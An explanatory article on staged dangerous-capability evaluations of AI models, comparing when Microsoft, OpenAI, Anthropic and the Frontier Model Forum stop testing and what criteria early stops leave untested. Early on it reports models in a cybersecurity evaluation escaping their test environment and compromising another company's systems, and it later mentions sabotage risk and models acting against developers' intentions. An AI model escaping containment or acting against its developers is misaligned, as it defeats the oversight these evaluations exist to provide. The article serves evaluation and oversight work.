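# Staged dangerous-capability evaluations that stop early: what they leave untested and how to check

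## What a staged evaluation is and what it means to stop early

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. Developers of advanced models run them before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The most realistic tests are slow and expensive, so developers often divide the work into stages, each with its own tests and rule for whether to continue. The faster, less expensive tests come first, and if their results look clearly safe, the developer skips the rest.

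### What the tests have to establish

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment well is impressive but not necessarily dangerous by this definition, because a novice would still lack centrifuges and fissile material. Evaluators call a capability a bottleneck when they think a harm can't happen without it. Hands-on laboratory skill is a common example for biological weapons.

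A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a developer says it must have stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a typical example: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. Thresholds can be much more exact. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider insider attacks by software developers who work in critical infrastructure and have no background in hacking. Their example threshold is met if a model can, 10% of the time, write code that spreads between machines inside the network and does damage. They want experts to agree on such a figure while the test is being designed, because a dispute about it after the results are in does far more harm.

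One threshold usually contains several criteria, each a specific thing the whole assessment has to establish about the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) breaks the CBRN thresholds in published safety frameworks into separate parts. One part defines who counts as a novice, and another defines which steps of an attack a plan must cover. Others cover whether the model instructs as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate, whether it improves people's plans beyond what public tools allow, and how reliably it does so. In the team's study using this scheme, plans that people wrote with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction, but the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, a difference that scoring instruction alone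 would have missed.

### One model, three stages

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the three main methods of testing for CBRN and cyber misuse are automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. A simple pipeline runs them in order of cost. For example, the developer of an imaginary model, Tern, might use this pipeline to find out whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

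The first stage uses automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical virology lab work, written by PhD-level virologists. In Tern's pipeline, these benchmarks serve as proxy tests, which are cheap tests whose scores stand in for a capability that is costly or unsafe to measure directly. As an example of the danger of direct testing, CSIS reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company.

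METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities, so it sets its cut-offs low. For LAB-Bench's laboratory-protocol questions, the template lists reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Suppose Tern's developer chose a cut-off of 50%, and Tern scores 35%.

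How well that 35% reflects Tern's ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training) to bring out the most a model can do. Tern may have scored low because it refused to answer some questions, and the developer can learn little from a refusal about what Tern knows. On longer tasks, the testers may have cut it off too soon. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Optimal stopping* that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what the newest models can do as agents. METR says that before anyone claims a model cannot do a task, testers should try as hard to get it to succeed as a malicious actor would with the model's full weights and code. That could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks.

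If Tern had scored above 50%, it would have gone on to expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries and question the model at length. They can adapt to its answers and look for its worst behaviour, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a key advantage over benchmarks. They might find that Tern is good at spotting the flaw in someone else's plan, even though it is mediocre at multiple choice. They probably wouldn't learn how much this would help someone, because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search.

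An uplift trial supplies the baseline, because it compares people with and without access to a model on the same task. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and gave them five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of mid-2025. The novices received no training in the techniques and no protocols, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

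Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few completions, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit, and the group with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial also recorded information that a question set does not contain. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently produced wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

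Tern never gets that far. Its developer stops at the benchmark score, with the criteria in the following state.

| Criterion | Stage that would test it | State when testing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tern knows the relevant laboratory methods | Benchmarks | Tested |
| Tern can troubleshoot an experiment from a written description | Benchmarks | Tested |
| Tern can improve a plan over a long exchange with an expert | Red-teaming | Not tested |
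| Tern helps a novice more than a search engine does | Uplift trial | Not tested |
| A novice can turn Tern's advice into results at the bench | Uplift trial | Not tested |

The untested rows do not by themselves show that the developer made a mistake. If Tern really knows very little biology, eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 novices may be a waste of time. But the developer needs an argument for drawing a conclusion about novices from a score on protocol questions. Without one, the row is a coverage gap, meaning a criterion that no completed stage tested and no completed stage's result settles.

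Real pipelines are less tidy than Tern's. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a sequence, from comparisons with older models to tests of bottlenecks and then simulated attacks, but adds that developers may run different kinds of test in parallel or go back and forth between them. It sees value in running an uplift study out of order to check whether the supposed bottlenecks are real.

### Two meanings of "pass"

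"Tern passed" can mean two opposite things. Among people who build evaluations, a model passes a task when it completes it, even if the task is breaking into a server. The common metric pass@k uses this sense, counting a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a release checklist, however, a model passes its safety tests when the testers find no dangerous capability. In that sense, a model that fails all forty hacking tasks has passed the evaluation. A column headed "pass rate" could use either sense.

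The terms "clearance" and "escalation" avoid this problem. Clearance is the decision that a model is below a threshold and needs no further stage. A false clearance is one given to a model that does have the capability. Escalation is the decision to send a model to the next stage or to apply safeguards, and it is the proper response when a model succeeds at enough of the dangerous tasks. The termination rule determines which results end testing.

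The evidence for escalating a model is stronger than the evidence for clearing it. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while a run of failures shows only that it did not do it under those conditions. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The Frontier Model Forum is more confident, at least about models well behind the frontier. It holds that comparing such a model with older ones can usually establish that it is below the threshold. The two positions are closer than they sound, because clearing a model is a much weaker claim than calling it safe. A clearance covers only one threshold, and only as far as the tests and the arguments behind them support it.

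### Skipped stages, skipped items and skipped attempts

Tern's developer skipped whole stages. Evaluators also stop early within a single test, by skipping items (individual questions or tasks) or repeated attempts at an item. They repeat items because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, allows both kinds of skipping and logs everything it skips. Its documentation, *Early Stopping*, calls items "samples" and repeated attempts "epochs".

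The distinction matters because skipping attempts can leave a criterion badly measured, but not untested. Suppose Tern completes a certain hacking task once in a hundred tries on average. Ten independent attempts will show no success about 90% of the time, and a hundred will show none about 37% of the time. An evaluator who stops after ten could easily issue a false clearance, but the test still measured the right ability, and more attempts would have corrected the error. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces AISI's optstop, a tool for deciding when to end a test run, which guards against this error by requiring more data once a model's estimated success rate falls below 1%.

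Skipping items is riskier because the remaining subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, as the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns. Adaptive tests choose the questions that reveal most about a model's overall ability and drop the others. Pilditch cites one method that needs up to 90% fewer items. In a set of 200 tasks on finding software vulnerabilities, five might concern one class of flaw. An evaluator could estimate the average score very well without those five, but the average wouldn't show whether the model can find that class of flaw, which matters if it is the one that would let an attacker into a power grid. Gekker and colleagues want test suites to cover different vulnerability types, attack contexts and programming languages, partly because a model's abilities may improve unevenly.

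An evaluation meant to skip only some attempts at each item can end up skipping whole items. Optstop keeps every item eligible for testing, but a second rule in the tool ends work on a whole group of items once the estimate for the group is precise enough. In one of Pilditch's nine validation settings, on a benchmark of writing tasks, optstop would have stopped after 54 of 2,000 planned trials. The plan was ten attempts at each of 200 items, so at least 146 items would never have been attempted.

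Across the nine settings, stopping early changed the overall score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is an excellent result for an evaluator who wants the overall score, but it doesn't help one whose criterion depends on a handful of the 146 items. Pilditch requires that the items within a group be exchangeable, which means roughly that no item carries special information because of which item it is, and advises separate groups for factors that may systematically affect performance. An evaluator who gives each criterion its own group can stop early in every group and still have some results for every criterion.

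Skipping a stage can cause either kind of loss. A later stage may measure the same thing as the earlier one but better, using stronger elicitation or harder questions. Skipping it then makes the result less precise, much as skipping attempts does. But the later stage may instead measure something else, as the trial with novices would have done for Tern, and running the benchmark more carefully can't replace that measurement.

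### Why anyone stops early

Even the cheapest stage can be expensive. A suite of 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items and five attempts per item, takes a million calls to the model, and Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars in computing. Later stages also need people. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants who attended every session each spent 156 hours in a fully equipped biosafety laboratory, and red-teaming uses specialists in the relevant field.

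Time is another reason to stop early. AISI observes that evaluations are getting longer while quick release cycles leave less time to run them. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and their paper is dated February 2026. A developer planning to release a model next month cannot wait for a trial on that schedule, and a developer whose model is far behind the frontier may see no reason to. Stopping early can also serve safety, if the evaluators use what they save on the models and tasks where the answer is still in doubt.

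These are good reasons to want an early clearance, but they aren't evidence of what the skipped stages would have found. Tern's developer knows that the model scored 35% on protocol questions and wants to conclude that a novice with Tern is no more dangerous than a novice with a search engine. When is an early result enough to answer what the later stages would have checked?

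## How published frameworks order their stages and when they stop

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for, the thresholds they use, and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches one. These frameworks also determine, sometimes only by implication, when an early result is enough to stop testing. Microsoft can finish evaluating a model before asking it any questions about weapons. OpenAI starts with tests of the dangerous capabilities themselves and lets a committee decide whether the results are enough. Anthropic no longer commits to any order of tests.

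### Microsoft screens for general ability

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 version, covers five capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, and manipulation of people at scale. The first stage tests none of the five directly. Instead, Microsoft runs benchmarks of six general abilities that it considers precursors of the dangerous ones:

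- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft accepts a benchmark for this stage only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. On an easier benchmark, every good model would score near the top, so an unusually strong one wouldn't stand out. The benchmark must also have enough prompts to average out the randomness in a model's answers and measure an advanced ability such as mathematical reasoning, not an application such as predicting financial markets.

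A model that shows "frontier capabilities" on these benchmarks goes on to Microsoft's deeper capability assessment. Any other model gets no further testing under the framework for now, though the company's general AI governance programme still applies to it. Microsoft's account of the screening gives no score at which a model counts as frontier, so an outsider with all the results might still be unable to tell whether a model should have gone on to the deeper assessment.

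The deeper assessment tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers attack the model, fine-tune it for the capability in question, and connect it to whatever tools would help it most. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability, and a high or critical rating means further review and safeguards before release. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers.

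Suppose Microsoft had built Tern, the imaginary model that scored 35% on laboratory-protocol questions. The first stage of this framework would not use that score. If Tern were mediocre at mathematics, planning and software, the framework would never require anyone to ask it about viruses. Superb performance on software, however, could lead to the full biology assessment despite Tern's poor biology score.

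Initial screening with general benchmarks is a sensible way to catch a model that is good at everything, but it is less suited to a model that is good at one thing. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends general benchmarks for a first comparison, but warns that two models can perform alike on them even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. Fine-tuning is an obvious way for this to happen. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model when the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A much smaller run on virology data could change a model's virology capabilities without changing its mathematics scores. Microsoft rescreens the models covered by its framework at least every six months, but it uses the same general benchmarks.

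Manipulation is an even harder case, because none of the six abilities has much to do with influencing people. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator currently available, and it intends to replace them with more direct tests of the five capabilities as those tests improve.

### OpenAI tests proxies and asks a committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment.

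OpenAI decides whether its framework applies to a model before testing it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, along with large changes to existing models. If a larger model stayed below High, the framework ordinarily requires nothing more of a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it). The exception is a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This exception is reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing the gain in a model that the framework didn't otherwise require them to test.

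OpenAI runs its full set of Scalable Evaluations, which are automated proxy tests, on covered models. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The biology tests cover five steps in developing a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI aims to run them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Using a version that almost never refuses addresses the possibility that Tern scored low only because it declined to answer.

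The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score has reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

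Because that rule says "may", low scores permit the group to stop but don't require it to, so a member who distrusts a low score can press for more tests. No particular result makes a deep dive compulsory either. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are working, but doesn't say how often. Although deep dives come last in the pipeline, they are OpenAI's main check on whether low automated scores can be trusted. Skipping one loses some information about a single model, but skipping them on every model would remove that check.

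A framework's priorities can leave some criteria untested from the start. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category but prioritizes biological tests, because biological weapons could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for both. That's a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model that is bad at helping someone grow viruses is also bad at helping them make a nerve agent. If the evaluators run no chemical tests, they need another argument for the chemical half of the threshold. Without one, that half is a coverage gap, however carefully they run the biological tests.

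The 2025 version has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI moved them to a list of subjects for further research, partly because a full study of nuclear weapons would need classified information. It still tests whether its models refuse to help with such weapons, but this measures a safeguard, not what the models could do without it. The gap may matter especially for radiological weapons, the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools.

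In May 2026 the company added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of Californian and European law. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The order of testing is the same in both, with automated proxies first and expert or outside evidence to validate them. The newer document is more explicit about what the proxies can do. Some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them hasn't thereby been shown to have reached it. ("Passing" here has the evaluators' sense of completing the task.)

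Success is still stronger evidence than failure, but success on a proxy is evidence only of what the proxy measures.

OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk in this document, but thinks that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The company hasn't yet settled on a way to assess this risk, so there is no early stage at which testing could stop.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was describing a different kind of stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of a certain type continues. This documentation is based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life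 into research in closed environments, internal use by employees, and external release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model can advance.

A reassuring result ends the testing in a pipeline like Tern's, whereas under the November arrangement it leads to more access for the model, and the evaluators then review the model again under the new conditions. The arrangement doesn't determine which capability tests they run each time, so a criterion could still go untested at all three points.

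### Anthropic gives up the fixed order

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. In October 2024, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation. The testers hadn't always prompted the model to reason step by step, or taken several answers and kept the best. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. In a preliminary assessment, though, weak elicitation can produce the same low score as a weak model, and either can end the testing.

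Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version, which took effect that July, has no fixed sequence of tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, using whatever evidence is appropriate.

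Anthropic still has something like a stopping rule, but it applies to the published analysis. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly available models. A new public model needs its own analysis between reports only if Anthropic decides that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Otherwise, the model can wait for the next report, where Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

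A modest upgrade may still be tested. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and each Risk Report must contain the capability evaluations of the models it covers. But where other frameworks use a low benchmark score to decide that a model needs no further assessment, Anthropic's policy now uses the judgement that the model is "not significantly more capable", and it doesn't define that judgement with a number.

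Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and need approval from both if their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information.

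An argument can be better than a checklist because a specialist who sees an odd result can follow it up, even if no stage of the pipeline requires it. But an argument is harder to check, because without defined stages, nobody can ask whether Anthropic skipped one. Anthropic admits a related difficulty, that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its list of required contents includes the evaluations it ran, but not the ones it considered and decided against.

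### The sequence that developers share

The Frontier Model Forum's order of relative, bottleneck and threat-simulation assessments describes industry practice, so no committee has endorsed it. It is useful because it shows what evaluators assume with each kind of early stop.

In a relative assessment, a developer compares a new model with older ones and can clear it on either of two grounds. The new model may be broadly weaker than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as one that needed safeguards, and the developer will apply the same safeguards again. The first ground is only as reliable as the assessment of the older model. If the developer cleared that model by comparison too, the reasoning goes back through several releases to the last model that had a full set of tests, and those tests may be out of date. The second ground doesn't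 establish how dangerous the new model would be without its safeguards, which matters if someone gets around them.

A bottleneck assessment can show, without a comparison to an older model, that some necessary capability would still be missing even if the new model were widely available. It depends on experts identifying the right bottleneck, which they can get wrong. A threat simulation, such as an uplift trial covering several steps of an attack, needs neither the older model nor the experts' choice of bottleneck. It can also measure how large the risk is and whether the planned safeguards would be adequate. A developer who stops after comparing the new model with an older one gets none of this information.

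Each step in the sequence replaces an assumption with a measurement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators usually run a simulation only when they can't identify a remaining bottleneck. This reserves the most expensive tests for the models that most need them, but the simulations then rarely test the assumption that an identified bottleneck would prevent harm.

| Framework | First stage | What can end testing | What may then not run |
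|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Benchmarks of six general abilities | No sign of frontier capability | All deeper tests of the five dangerous capabilities |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automated proxies for the dangerous capabilities | Scores below the indicative thresholds, if the Safety Advisory Group is satisfied | Red-teaming, laboratory studies, outside assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed first stage | An argument that the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer accept | Whatever tests the argument doesn't use |
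| Frontier Model Forum, April 2025 | Comparison with earlier models | A weaker result than a safe model's, or a similar result with the same safeguards | Bottleneck tests and threat simulations |

### Stopping by assuming the worst

A developer can also end testing by treating a threshold as reached without proof. OpenAI says it has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even with no direct evidence that it had. A short Bloomberg notice, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk.

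Assuming that a model has reached a threshold is the safer mistake for that threshold, because the worst outcome is that a harmless model carries safeguards it doesn't need. The developer also saves the time it would have spent trying to prove that the model falls below it. But the assumption doesn't establish whether the model has reached the next threshold up. If Tern's developer assumed that Tern could help a novice make a known weapon, it would still have to find out whether Tern could help an expert make a new one, and safeguards chosen with novices in mind might not stop the expert.

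On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this judgement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. A model at the Critical threshold can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

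Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. These aims conflicted, because evaluating a model that may be able to break out of its test environment is itself a security risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements but many other workloads were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

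On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI could confirm this only because it kept testing after deciding to take precautions. If it had stopped on 7 August, it would have had many of the same safeguards but known much less about the capabilities they needed to guard against.

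The case also arose before OpenAI had finished revising the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI was rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the September announcement still linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the existing version.

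Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was below AI R&D-4, the company's threshold at the time for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Under its policy, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic did not rely solely on its conclusion that the model was below the threshold, and also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

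Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing precautions against helping people with basic technical training develop biological and chemical weapons, whatever a particular new model can do. Further testing of whether the model helps such people may therefore change little about its release. The open question is whether the model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold, at which a well-funded team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Tests of help for novices would provide little evidence about this, even with a stricter cut-off, so an evaluator who assumes a model has reached the lower threshold needs new tests for the higher one.

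### The argument over proportion

Developers defend early stopping mainly as a way to keep testing effort proportionate. Microsoft points out that it develops and uses a wide range of models, many of them built for speed and efficiency, and that a light screening lets it concentrate on the few that might be dangerous. OpenAI similarly argues that because new training methods let it release better models more often, it needs tests it can repeat at that pace. Anthropic would let a developer cover a broad group of models with one analysis, and wants regulators to spare small companies unnecessary work.

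The best argument for proportionate testing is that requiring too many tests can make each one worse. Anthropic once required itself to repeat its evaluations every three months. It missed the deadline by three days because its staff were improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. A requirement to run every stage on every model could cause more rushed tests, because specialists who must red-team many weak models will have less time for the strong ones.

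Critics object more to how little the frameworks specify than to the principle of proportion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, with a more sensible account of how evaluations and safeguards fit together. It also calls the document underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially on the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. It complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework doesn't commit the company to much.

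The same complaint applies to the early stages. Microsoft describes its screening without stating a cut-off, and OpenAI describes its indicative thresholds without giving their values, but METR's template policy lists benchmark scores that a reader can compare with a model's results. For the deeper assessment, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science is young and the models vary. That reasoning is fair for a judgement that draws on many kinds of evidence, but less persuasive for automated benchmarks, which produce a number anyway. A developer could publish its cut-off and explain any later change.

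*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, makes a second criticism, about timing. It objects to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI holds that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and should be handled through usage rules, monitoring and action by society at large. The post accepts that much of the response has to come from society but argues that a developer must track and evaluate risks "long before they become problems". I think the post has the stronger argument. The best response to persuasion may well lie outside the company, but the people who have to respond would still benefit from knowing how persuasive the next model is.

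Developers can cite the Astra case as evidence that the staged approach worked, since a few days of internal evaluations led to a larger round of tests and then to a firm conclusion. Critics can say that OpenAI had very little time between the first warning and the need to act, and was still rewriting its rules when it needed them. But the dispute is mostly about models that the first stage clears, and Astra was escalated. A model that doesn't trigger the deeper tests leaves no comparable record. To learn whether the first stage clears the right models, a developer would have to run the later stages on some that it had already cleared. OpenAI's periodic deep dives could do this if they included such models.

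## Working out which later criteria an early clearance settles

An early stop can make a result less accurate or leave a criterion untested, depending on what the skipped stages would have measured. If a skipped stage would have measured a different criterion, stopping early leaves a coverage gap unless the early result implies what that stage would have found.

### Comparing criteria instead of stages

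An evaluator can tell the two losses apart by imagining a flawless version of the early stage, with unlimited attempts, ideal prompts and no refusals. If that version's result would answer the later stage's question, the two stages share a criterion. Otherwise, the later stage measures something else.

Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, scored 35% on laboratory-protocol questions. A second stage with ten times as many protocol questions would test the same criterion, because it would be redundant if the first stage had measured Tern's score without error. An uplift trial would test a different criterion, because even an error-free score on protocol questions wouldn't show how much Tern helps novices.

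The Frontier Model Forum describes a common same-criterion stage in which some developers start with a subset of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern. Stopping after the subset gives them a rougher estimate of the same score, if the subset covers every kind of question that matters. The Forum also describes a case where the criterion changes. A model may gain a new type of input or output that could help someone at a laboratory bench, and this may justify a thorough assessment even if the model's general benchmark scores are below the frontier. For example, if Tern could watch an experiment through a camera, adding more written questions would not measure how useful that was.

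A single later stage, such as expert red-teaming, may both bring out more of the knowledge that the benchmark measured and test whether Tern can improve a plan over a long conversation. The evaluator therefore has to compare the stages criterion by criterion. If both stages test a criterion, a lower cut-off or more attempts in the early stage can make up for skipping the later one. For a criterion that only the later stage tests, the evaluator has to run that stage or argue that the early result already implies what the later result would be.

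### What a missing capability rules out

The argument usually relies on a capability that the harm requires. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's version, which they call an inability safety case, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Evaluators choose proxy tasks that they believe closely track the capabilities needed for severe harm, and they treat a model's failure on those tasks as evidence that it can't cause the harm.

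If a harm requires both capabilities A and B, a model without B can't cause it, however good it is at A, so the evaluator can leave A untested. But if A and C together are also enough to cause the harm, the lack of B rules out only one way of causing it.

For example, suppose the harm is the theft of a document from a safe. A burglar has to get into the building (A), and then either crack the safe (B) or persuade an employee to open it (C). A burglar who can't get into the building can't steal the document by either route. One who gets in but can't crack the safe may still be able to persuade an employee to open it.

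An examiner tests a burglar in three stages. The first is a written test about safes, the second uses real doors and safes, and the third is a full rehearsal with actors playing the employees. The burglar fails the written test badly, and the examiner stops.

| Criterion | Stage 1: written test | Stage 2: real doors and safes | Stage 3: full rehearsal | State after stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
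| Can crack a safe (B) | Tests it | Tests it more accurately | | Tested, with some loss of accuracy |
| Can steal the document by cracking the safe (A and B) | | | Tests it | Not tested, but ruled out by the lack of B |
| Can get into the building (A) | | Tests it | | Coverage gap |
| Can persuade an employee (C) | | | Tests it | Coverage gap |
| Can steal the document by persuasion (A and C) | | | Tests it | Coverage gap |

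The examiner may not need both remaining stages to close the three gaps. If the burglar can't get through the doors in the second stage, persuasion won't help him, and the examiner can drop persuasion from the list and record why. If he gets through easily, the answer depends on C, which only the rehearsal tests. Software testers face the same problem with conditions joined by "and" and "or", and have formal rules for covering them.

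Real capabilities are a matter of degree, but the logic also works with probabilities. The chance of completing a route can't be higher than the chance of completing any one of its steps:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

If a model manages B in 2% of attempts, the first route succeeds at most 2% of the time, as long as B is no easier in a real attack than in the test. That rate may still be too high, because an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 2% chance, would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

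For both routes together, the limit is:

P(harm) ≤ P(B) + P(C)

If nobody has tested C, P(C) could be anything up to 1, and the formula gives no useful limit. Measuring B more accurately might reduce the first term from 2% to 1%, but it wouldn't change the second.

Some early clearances are based on a model's general weakness rather than its lack of a necessary capability. In METR's template policy, a model must score below a set figure on every general benchmark in a list to fall below the general capability threshold. That result is supposed to settle all the later criteria at once, on the assumption that a generally weak model is also weak at anything dangerous. Evidence for this assumption has to come from comparing many models, because it is about which abilities tend to occur together.

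### Thresholds with "or" in them

A model can often meet a published threshold in more than one way. It can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity either by exploiting unknown flaws or by carrying out new kinds of attack. An evaluator can stop and escalate after confirming either capability, but has to rule out both to clear the model. A model that is poor at finding unknown flaws might still plan an original attack that uses stolen passwords.

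The word "or" can also join two measurements of the same thing. In the OpenAI framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An evaluator testing a new model before release can't observe those months, so an early clearance has to rely on the leading indicator. This makes the evaluation less accurate but still tests the criterion, because both indicators concern the automation of AI research.

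### When the inference holds

For a low score on one capability to rule out a harm, several things have to be true:

- Every route to the harm needs the capability, at the level the evaluator tested.
- The person using the model can't supply it.
- No tool can supply it, for as long as the clearance lasts.
- No other model can supply it.

Experts can be wrong about the routes. The Frontier Model Forum admits that evaluators may specify a bottleneck incorrectly, and gives the example of thinking up new biological threats. Experts agree that this is a bottleneck, but a model that fails the test may still help with a weapon in ways nobody evaluated, for instance if the attacker already has an idea.

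A capability can also be worth testing without being a bottleneck. Gekker and colleagues recommend prioritizing bottlenecks, the most challenging parts of the work, and capabilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. An evaluator can use all three to decide when to escalate, but can justify stopping only when the model lacks a bottleneck capability, because the model can't complete the route without it. A model that can't attack a thousand companies at once may still be able to attack one, and a skilled attacker may be able to do the most challenging part alone.

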